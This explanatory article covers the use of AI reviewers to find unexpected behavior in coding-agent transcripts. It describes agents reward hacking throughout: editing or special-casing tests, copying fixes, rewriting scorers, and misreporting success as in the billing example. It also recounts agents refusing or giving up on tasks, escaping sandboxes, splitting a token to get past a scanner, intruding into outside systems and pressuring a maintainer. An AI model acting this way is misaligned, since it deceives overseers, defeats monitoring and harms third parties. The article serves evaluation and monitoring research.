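# Using AI reviewers to find unanticipated behavior in coding agents' transcripts

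## What transcript review is and why test scores are not enough

Transcript review means reading the full record of what an AI agent did, as well as checking whether its final result was right. A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code, then reads the results and takes the next step. The transcript of each session contains the instructions, the model's messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls with their outputs. Transcripts can be as long as novels, so evaluators increasingly use a second AI model to read them. It is still unclear how much that second model can find when nobody has told it what to look for.

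### A session in which the tests pass

In an invented example, a shop's billing code should charge 17.96 for an order of 19.95 with a 10 percent discount. It charges 17.95 because it drops fractions of a cent instead of rounding them. One of the repository's 42 tests checks this case and fails. A user asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

The agent opens the billing file and runs the tests, of which 41 pass and one fails. It changes the rounding and reruns the tests, and now three others fail because other parts of the code relied on the old behavior. It undoes the change, replaces the expected value 17.96 with 17.95 in the test file, and runs the tests again. All 42 pass. In its closing message, it tells the user that it has resolved the rounding issue and that the whole test suite passes.

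A grader that runs the tests on the finished repository gives this session full marks, but the seventh of the agent's eight steps shows that the shop still undercharges by a cent and that the test that would have caught the error is gone.

Some graders guard against edits to the test files. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects, restores those files before grading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that models gained nothing by editing them on that benchmark. Restoring the test files does not stop an agent from disabling a check inside the program itself, as one OpenAI model did in CAISI's logs.

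### Terms

An action is one tool call together with the output it returned, and the billing session has eight. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies tools, prompts and context. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which is called a chain of thought. In the billing session, it might explain why the agent changed the test, or it might not, since a chain of thought may be absent, summarized or incomplete.

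The agent was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score or reward without doing the intended work. CAISI's *Background* to its study of the problem traces the term to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for results during training and may learn unintended ways of earning the reward. For tests of finished models, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, uses the term "evaluation cheating", which means exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. By that definition, a model has cheated if its result no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to know, whether or not the model knew it was doing wrong.

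A reviewer is an AI model that reads transcripts and reports on what the agent did. A scanner is a narrower, automated check for one named pattern. It either matches text or gives a reviewer a rubric, a written definition with examples for deciding whether the behavior is present. A text-matching scanner that lists every session in which an agent wrote to a test file would catch the billing session, but also every honest session in which an agent added a new test. A reviewer can tell these apart using a rubric that counts only edits that weaken or remove an existing check.

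Three figures describe the mistakes reviewers make. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain 20 real cases of reward hacking, and a reviewer flags 30 sessions, 16 of them correctly.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the reviewer flags: 16/20, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real cases: 16/30, or 53 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that the reviewer flags: 14/980, or 1.4 percent.

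When the behavior is rare, precision can be low even if the false-positive rate is also low. With only 2 real cases in the 1,000 sessions, the same recall and false-positive rate give fewer than 2 true flags and 14 false ones, so precision drops to about 10 percent. Behavior can be this rare in practice. On two of the three benchmarks that Hamin and Edelman list, each type of successful cheating accounted for 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the logs, compared with 4.8 percent on the third. All of these figures are lower bounds.

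### How scores mislead

The billing session's score is too high. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had the same problem on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, and it had three to choose from only because it had looked for cheating.

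Scores can also be too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed transcripts from the airline version of τ-Bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They used AI judges to flag doubtful gradings, then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: the policy contradicted the answer key, the instructions were ambiguous, or the database or grading contained errors. With those tasks removed, the average rate at which 13 agents solved a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. An earlier review of logs, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), found a different fault in the same family of tests, where one official scaffold included actual test items among the worked examples it showed the model.

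An accurate score can still leave out what matters most to the agent's user. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that these problems call for better tests, but they doubt that even careful designers can foresee every shortcut as tasks grow longer. They also argue that how an agent succeeds matters, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a loophole may not carry over to a slightly different setting. A more awkward objection is that AI reviewers with complicated rubrics reintroduce the same problems. They respond that looking for a specific behavior in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but it applies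 only to behavior that somebody has already specified.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

Unanticipated behavior is behavior that no rule, rubric or test in use was written to detect. A failure familiar to one team can therefore be unanticipated for another team whose checks weren't written to detect it.

The behavior may be of a kind that nobody has described. For example, nobody had described agents copying a bug's official fix from the repository's version history until SWE-bench users noticed it.

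Unanticipated behavior may be a known kind of behavior in a new form. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) wanted to count how often models refused to carry out cybersecurity tasks. They first scanned for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few cases. When they read the transcripts, they saw that the wording of refusals varied, especially between model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

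Unanticipated behavior may also be a known kind of behavior that turns up where nobody was looking for it. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents rewrite code that the designers have removed, but the original code was still in the version history. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) found that agents were copying it. The same loophole in SWE-bench was already public by then.

The three ways of checking transcripts differ in which of these they could catch:

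| | Fixed rule | General instruction to look for cheating | Search without categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind | No, except by luck | Only if the reviewer sees that it is wrong | Yes, if it stands out and a person sees that it is wrong |
| Known kind, new form | Only if the wording or command still matches | Often | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Known kind, nobody looking | Yes, once someone runs the rule there | Yes, if the reviewer knows the kind and someone runs it there | Yes, on the same conditions |

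A reviewer given only a general instruction may not catch a new kind of behavior. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, an action in which an agent had searched the version history for the official fix, and asked whether anything about it was suspicious or problematic. The model called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the known exploit, it immediately flagged the same action. This single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a reviewer can have all the evidence and still not recognize that it indicates a problem.

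People can guide a reviewer without listing every offense. The rubric in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* has categories for each benchmark's known risks and an "other" category for the rest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests giving the reviewer the expected solution and asking it to flag any success that differs from it. The reviewer then doesn't need to know the trick in advance, but this method requires an expected solution, which a benchmark usually has and an ordinary user's request usually does not. People must also sort the legitimate alternatives from the cheats.

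In a search without categories, the machine only points a person to unusual patterns, and the person decides what they are. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their version may miss a behavior that occurs in very few sessions.

### The 6,390-transcript study

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, published one of the first large reviews of agent transcripts. AISI's main statistic is the pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts. It did the review because a pass rate doesn't show why a model failed. Failures caused by a software bug, a poorly configured tool or a refusal all look like lack of skill. Two models with similar pass rates may also differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

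The agents worked on 71 private "capture-the-flag" tasks, security puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string. Nine model checkpoints (released versions of models) tried each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The checkpoints came from two developers, whom AISI anonymized as A and B, and were released publicly between February 2024 and May 2025. The scaffold ran a simple loop in which the model commented, called a tool and read the output. If a message had no tool call, the scaffold inserted a prompt to continue. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right string, filled its context window, or used 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

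Judged by pass rates alone, the models improved steadily. The newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of the tasks, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. AISI's researchers then read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, counted messages and tool calls across the whole collection, and used keyword searches and an AI scanner to follow up on what they had noticed.

The worst fault was in model B4. About 30 percent of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and in those, 95 percent of the model's messages were some variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate had counted these attempts as failures like any others. Model B5 refused at least once in 10 percent of its transcripts, and 31 percent carried a warning that the request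 violated the developer's usage policy. (AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary, attributes the refusals and the warnings to two different agents; the full study has both under B5.)

Other models did not use the scaffold as intended. AISI told them to call a tool at every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than three quarters of their messages, and the automatic prompts to continue accumulated in their context. A3 and A4 barely used their reasoning mode, although the researchers set it to high.

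Some models also gave up. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages and made fewer tool calls as a task went on. When giving up on one task, A1 began its message with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and went on to explain that the obstacle was insurmountable. In the failed attempts that AISI scanned, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60 percent of their messages.

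These figures are rough. The scanner, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked one message at a time for one statement at a time. It was given neither the chain of thought nor the tool calls, it covered only a subset of the tasks, and the researchers spot-checked its answers without measuring its error rates. It also reported almost no refusals by B5, although the keyword search had found refusals in a tenth of B5's transcripts. Part of this gap may come from counting messages rather than transcripts, since one refusal in a session of several hundred messages is a tiny share of the messages. AISI did not rerun the tasks with the faults repaired, so it is unknown how much better B4 would have done.

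The study's more lasting result is its division of labor between people and the scanner. People found the odd behavior by reading transcripts, and the scanner then looked for statements from a fixed list that they had drawn up. The study did not test whether an AI reviewer could have proposed that list, although AISI named automatic proposals as a possible improvement.

The nine models are now old, and the scans had already found almost no giving up in the newest two. By July 2026, AISI was reporting a different problem. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it had tested for cheating attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tasks. The AI monitor used for that finding read whole sessions, including both reasoning and actions. Cheating raises a model's score when it succeeds, whereas the refusals of 2025 had lowered scores.

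## What has been found in coding agents, and how it was first noticed

The misbehavior publicly reported on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, is mostly coding agents cheating to raise their score. Outside benchmarks, agents have got past security restrictions and broken into other organizations' systems, sometimes during tests that their operators believed were sealed off from the internet. It matters who or what noticed each case first, because a case is evidence that AI review can find unanticipated behavior only if an AI reviewer found it without being told to look for it, rather than a network alarm or an angry outsider bringing it to light.

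### Five kinds of reward hack

Most of the cheating that people have reported on coding benchmarks is of five kinds.

The agent may change the tests or write code that recognizes them. For *ImpossibleBench*, published in October 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave agents tests that contradicted the task. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others special-cased the tests by writing code that checked for a test's exact input and returned the output needed to pass the test. For example, if one test wrongly treats 7 as not prime, a function for recognizing prime numbers might contain an extra line for 7.

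The agent may copy a fix from the repository's history. Many benchmarks take a bug that developers have already fixed and ask the agent to fix it again. The agent can look up the answer if its copy of the repository still contains the later changes. SWE-bench users reported agents doing this in 2025. The benchmark's maintainers had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They called the fault an ordinary bug, patched it, and said it had taken so long to surface partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed SWE-bench score of 81.4 percent, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the version history.

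The agent may fetch a published answer from the internet. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), a study for the code editor company Cursor, shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 doing this while working on a bug in the open-source database Druid. The model queried GitHub for the list of files that the official fix had changed, then reproduced the fix.

The agent may read the grader's files, such as hidden tests or expected answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests.

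Finally, the agent may exploit the scoring code itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program. On another task, it redefined equality so that comparing its output with the correct answer always returned true.

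One session can combine several of these. o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. It searched the running program for the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time the routine properly.

Reward hacking can also happen without any such conspicuous action. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents visible tests that exercise each feature separately and holds back tests that combine the features as a real user would. Code written only for the visible tests will pass those and fail the hidden ones, and the transcript may show only ordinary programming.

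### The evidence from 2025

METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks before the model's release. It found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was about 30 percent, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. Wang and colleagues quote METR as finding reward hacking in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs, but that figure fits only RE-Bench. METR offers several possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have primed the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the scaffolding was different.

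METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. When they found reward hacking in a group of related tasks, they read all of o3's runs on that group and found far more, because many attempts to hack had failed and so had not raised the score. On HCAST, a score can't exceed 1, so a successful cheat looks like any other success. There, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and told it in general terms to look for cheating and unintended ways to get a high score. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for people to read.

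METR also tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases: two were found by both methods, two only by the AI reviewer, and one only by checking high scores. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but because each method missed cases the other found, METR warned that its totals might be significant underestimates. It had also spent little time on the reviewer's prompt.

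People also had trouble telling whether a model had cheated. On the programming-contest task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were on the machine. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. In other cases, the reader had to know the task well and read the code closely to tell whether anything was wrong.

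o3 often seemed able to tell that its behavior was not what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, instructions not to cheat made little difference. o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of 20 runs with the original prompt, in 80 percent when told not to cheat, and in 70 percent when told not to reward hack. OpenAI also ran METR's classifier over o3's private reasoning on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases along with 10 random ones. METR's readers confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking, but a check this small gives little evidence of how many cases the classifier missed.

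*ImpossibleBench* removed the need to judge each session for cheating. It uses tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, with tests that a model altered to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one. An agent that follows the task can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating. The designers ran each altered SWE-bench test against the official fix and against an empty one, and discarded the test if either passed. They told agents to give the written task priority, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong.

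OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the simpler one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Prompt wording had a large effect on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting tasks under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt only reduced cheating from 66 to 54 percent. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

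The agents' cheating methods differed by developer. *ImpossibleBench* sorts them into four types: editing tests, special-casing them, redefining how values are compared, and keeping a hidden count so that the same input gives different results on different calls. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, each method accounted for more than 14 percent of cheating by OpenAI's models. When Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated, they edited the tests more than 79 percent of the time. A scanner that looks only for edited tests would therefore miss much of the cheating by OpenAI's models.

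These rates come from tasks with no honest way to succeed, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. But the tasks do produce sessions known to involve cheating, which are useful for testing reviewers. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks and 42 to 65 percent on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

### Measurements from 2026

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents three tasks. Each task asks the agent to build a program that makes predictions from a table of data, and each contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. Agents could succeed honestly on two of the three tasks.

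In the first task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

Here *x* is the row's 50 features, *β* is a set of fixed weights, and *b*ₑ is an offset that belongs to entity *e* and is unrelated to the features. The most a legitimate program can learn is *β*ᵀ*x*. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can also recover the offset by averaging an entity's known values. This doesn't help on the hidden test, which has new entities. In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so the right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

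Seven agents did 180 runs each, and half of the runs had an added rule that warned against leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether each final program was a reward hack. They said yes in 57.1 percent of their decisions.

| Agent | All runs (%) | Basic prompt (%) | With added rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
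| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Overall | 57.1 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's low figure is misleading because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, the rate was 46.8 percent. The added rule clearly helped only with GPT-5.4 and, to a lesser degree, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task mattered more than the prompt. Reward hacking accounted for 82.5 percent of decisions on the entity task, 72.5 percent on the near-copies and 16.3 percent on the coin flips.

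I would be careful with the word "cheating" here.

The judges' instructions also count a program as a hack if it overfits the public test through ordinary optimization, with no intent to exploit anything. Looking up an entity's average is a standard technique in data analysis, and the basic prompt didn't rule it out, so the 54.0 percent under the added rule is better evidence of misconduct than the 60.2 percent without it. Another AI judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88 percent of their hacked runs, but an agent could show awareness by either taking pride in the shortcut or doubting it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its hacked runs and explicitly questioned it in 1.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent. Prasad and colleagues measured how often agents use a known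 shortcut. Their judges knew which shortcut each task contained and saw the hidden test scores, and an ordinary reviewer would have much less information.

The Cursor study examined a benchmark in normal use, SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real bugs from public repositories. An AI auditor read 731 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on these bugs. The auditor saw the problem and the whole session, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether Claude had retrieved a known fix. It concluded that Claude had done so in 63 percent of the successful runs. Across all 731 sessions, Claude found the fix on the public web in 57 percent and in the repository's history in 9 percent. SWE-bench had already repaired the history leak, but Cursor's copies predated the repair.

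Jain then closed off both routes by deleting the history and limiting internet access to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The score of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

The auditor's figure measures how often the agent used a retrieved fix, while the drop in score shows how often it needed one. If 63 percent of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55 tasks in every 100, but the model solved only 14 fewer when the routes to those fixes were closed. If the sealed environment really did keep the answers out, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those 55 tasks without looking them up. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, and notes that agents cheated more when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

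On public leaderboards, the people submitting an agent may cheat as well. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, credits its community with finding several cases and distinguishes cheating by submitters from cheating by agents. One company had stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program, and another had uploaded the tests with its agent, which the company said was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both agents from the leaderboard. A third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself a notes file, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero.

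Submitters must now supply transcripts for all passing runs, and an AI judge will check them for reward hacking. Checking only passing runs suits a leaderboard, where only passes count, but it leaves out failed attempts, which made up many of METR's cases. A transcript may also contain no sign of solutions hidden in the agent's own program.

Wang and colleagues object that reading transcripts comes too late, because it finds cheating only after it has happened. Their tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent attack the benchmark in advance. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, it reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically marked every test as passed. These results are a good argument for auditing benchmarks before release. But BenchJack uses eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents to guide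 its search, so it also starts from what people have already seen. It also needs a scoring system to attack, which an ordinary user's repository doesn't have.

The evidence on whether better models cheat more is mixed. As Rogero points out, the Cursor study found that better models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, but the exception was Claude models. *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models.

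### Failures beyond the benchmarks

Agents also misbehave in ordinary work. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organization, that searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Both behaviors were common, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. While staff were using it under monitoring, it began to do things that the company's pre-release tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the model instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed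 environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, reassembled them while the program ran, and openly stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and it judged what they missed to be of low severity. This is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch a new kind of failure, because OpenAI built them around these same failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly complained that OpenAI had not explained why the earlier system caught the incident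 only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behavior that nobody expected. OpenAI says monitored use led to the discovery, but doesn't say whether a person or an automated monitor saw the problem first.

A more serious incident was already under way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that escaped isolation during training and cybersecurity tests, left messages for one another in a shared software store, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the store as a message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the store and restarted the tests. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity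 involving credentials, and the next day OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to the intrusion.

OpenAI had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly, though OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. In the May sighting, a person saw part of the behavior but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it, which suggests a different weakness.

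AISI's case also began with an alarm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on July 28, 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Using a scan of the transcripts and expert reading, AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agent behind the worst of them had invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused.

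AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The behavior started on July 25, three days before the alert. People on GitHub challenged the code while the agent was still running, so outsiders may well have realized something was wrong before AISI did.

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own old transcripts, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two days later, the company began checking 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it identified three incidents within a day. A configuration error had left the test machines online, although Claude had been told in its prompts that they were offline. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another,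 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

The AI agents that Anthropic had assigned to the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and found them only while collecting material for METR's outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

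In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to its surroundings as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, run on the Mythos 5 session, flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about half. Pre-release audits hadn't revealed the behavior either, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

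### Who noticed first

The table leaves out *ImpossibleBench* and *BaitBench*, whose designers set the traps themselves.

| Case | First noticed by | Did a rule for it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on RE-Bench | Odd scores, then human readers | No |
| o3 on HCAST | AI reviewer, with people checking | Only a general instruction to look for cheating |
| Fixes copied from SWE-bench's history | Outside users | No; the benchmark's own safeguard had failed |
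| Opus 4.8 retrieving known fixes | AI reviewer | Yes, the auditor looked for exactly this |
| ForgeCode downloading solutions | Outside users | No routine AI review yet |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff or monitors during internal use | No, and release tests missed it |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Staff saw early signs; a security alert led to the cause | For unusual use of credentials; reasoning monitors were not running |
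| AISI's July incident | Security alert, possibly after outside users | For unusual network traffic only |
| First three Claude incidents | AI search of old transcripts | Yes, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth Claude incident | Staff found the missed transcripts, then a scan | Yes, but the first search had not covered them |

An AI reviewer was the first to notice the behavior in three of the ten rows, and in two of those it was looking for something specific that people already knew about. On HCAST, the third, it worked from a general instruction, but METR still needed people to separate the real cases from the false alarms. The copying on Commit0, found through a search without categories, is a better example of AI-assisted discovery, though a person still had to recognize the problem. In the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, ordinary security rules detected the effects of the agents'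 behavior. Those rules would not have detected an agent that quietly weakened a test.

In several of the other rows, nobody was using AI review, so those rows don't show that it failed. The more practical lesson is about coverage. OpenAI's monitors were switched off for the relevant tests, AISI had no monitor built for the purpose, and Anthropic's first search didn't include the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

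The known cases are also a skewed sample because companies decide what to publish. An intrusion into someone else's systems is hard to keep quiet, but companies rarely report a minor violation that a monitor stopped. This probably makes AI review look worse than it is. However, the sample also leaves out behavior that both people and monitors missed, which makes every method look better. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, the oldest from January until August, and were discovered only because another company had disclosed its own. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behavior. Until more organizations do the same, it will be hard to estimate from the number of known cases how common they are.

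## What a transcript shows and what it leaves out

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one because a set of transcripts never reached the reviewer. Preparation therefore starts with checking that the number of stored transcripts matches the number of runs launched. Dubois and colleagues similarly checked that every combination of model and test in their cybersecurity tests had the same number of runs. They also dropped empty and unfinished runs, which makes sense when counting refusals but is riskier when searching for misbehavior. AISI's staff stopped every run during the July incident, so a filter for completed runs could have removed the sessions that mattered most.

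### Which records to keep

The record consists mainly of the sequence of instructions, messages, tool calls and outputs. Dubois and colleagues add timestamps, token counts and error codes, and also file operations and network requests if the test machine logs them. Error messages are worth keeping in full. Researchers noticed only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

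Tool calls need some translation before a reviewer or scanner can compare them. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) describe a system that collects evidence about benchmark runs from the software that launches and scores them. They found that the same label on a tool call can mean a shell command in one scaffold and a file path in another, so their system ignores the label and reads the call's contents. It also identifies the files and internet addresses each shell command touches, and marks as unresolved anything it can't parse. Even then, a program can open a network connection that no command mentions, and only a network log would show it.

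The record should also include the agent's finished files. In one run where the agent cheated, nobody had saved its final program, and Zheng and colleagues could examine the program only because the transcript contained the agent's edits.

Each session also needs a record of the model and its settings, the scaffold, the available tools, the limits on tokens or steps, the task text and the score. Dubois and colleagues suggest attaching a written solution when the aim is to find unintended shortcuts. The score can be stored but withheld from the reviewer, as Jain did with the auditor in the Cursor study, which prevents a pass or a fail from biasing the verdict.

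Logs often contain passwords and personal details, which someone has to remove before review. Deleting them can destroy evidence. OpenAI's long-running model got past a scanner by splitting a login token in two, and a reviewer could not see this if both halves had been deleted. Replacing each secret and each fragment with its own placeholder, used consistently throughout the log, would keep the split visible.

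### Joining the pieces of one session

A coding agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own instructions and context. The main transcript then contains the request and the sub-agent's short report, but none of the commands the sub-agent ran. If the sub-agent deletes a failing test and reports that the suite now passes, a reviewer who reads only the main transcript can't tell that the test was deleted.

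A sub-agent's record should include the identifier of the tool call that launched it, so that the reviewer can read the record at that point in the main session. Timestamps matter when several sub-agents work at once, because one may change a file that another is about to read.

A transcript of a long session may also lack the agent's earlier actions. When the text outgrows the model's context window, many scaffolds replace the older messages with a summary that the model writes. A log that keeps only the latest context then contains the agent's account of its earlier actions instead of the actions themselves. The record should include both the original messages and the summary, and mark where the summary replaced them. This also affects how harshly to judge the agent, because it may have broken an instruction without knowing if the summary left that instruction out.

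### When to split a long session

Some sessions are too long for a reviewer to read at once, and even in a shorter one, a single bad action among several hundred is easy to overlook. Splitting the transcript into pieces helps with both problems. This works well for behavior that is complete in one message, such as a refusal, but badly for a hack whose two halves can end up in different pieces.

One task in Zheng and colleagues' collection asked the agent to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answer files, converted them into the required output format, and passed all ten tests. Suppose the session had 300 actions, with the download at action 60 and the conversion at action 250, and was cut into three equal pieces. The first piece would show the agent fetching files from a public repository,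 which might look like an attempt to read the documentation. The third would show a short script converting one data file into another. Even if the pieces overlapped by 20 or 30 actions, none would contain both the download and the conversion.

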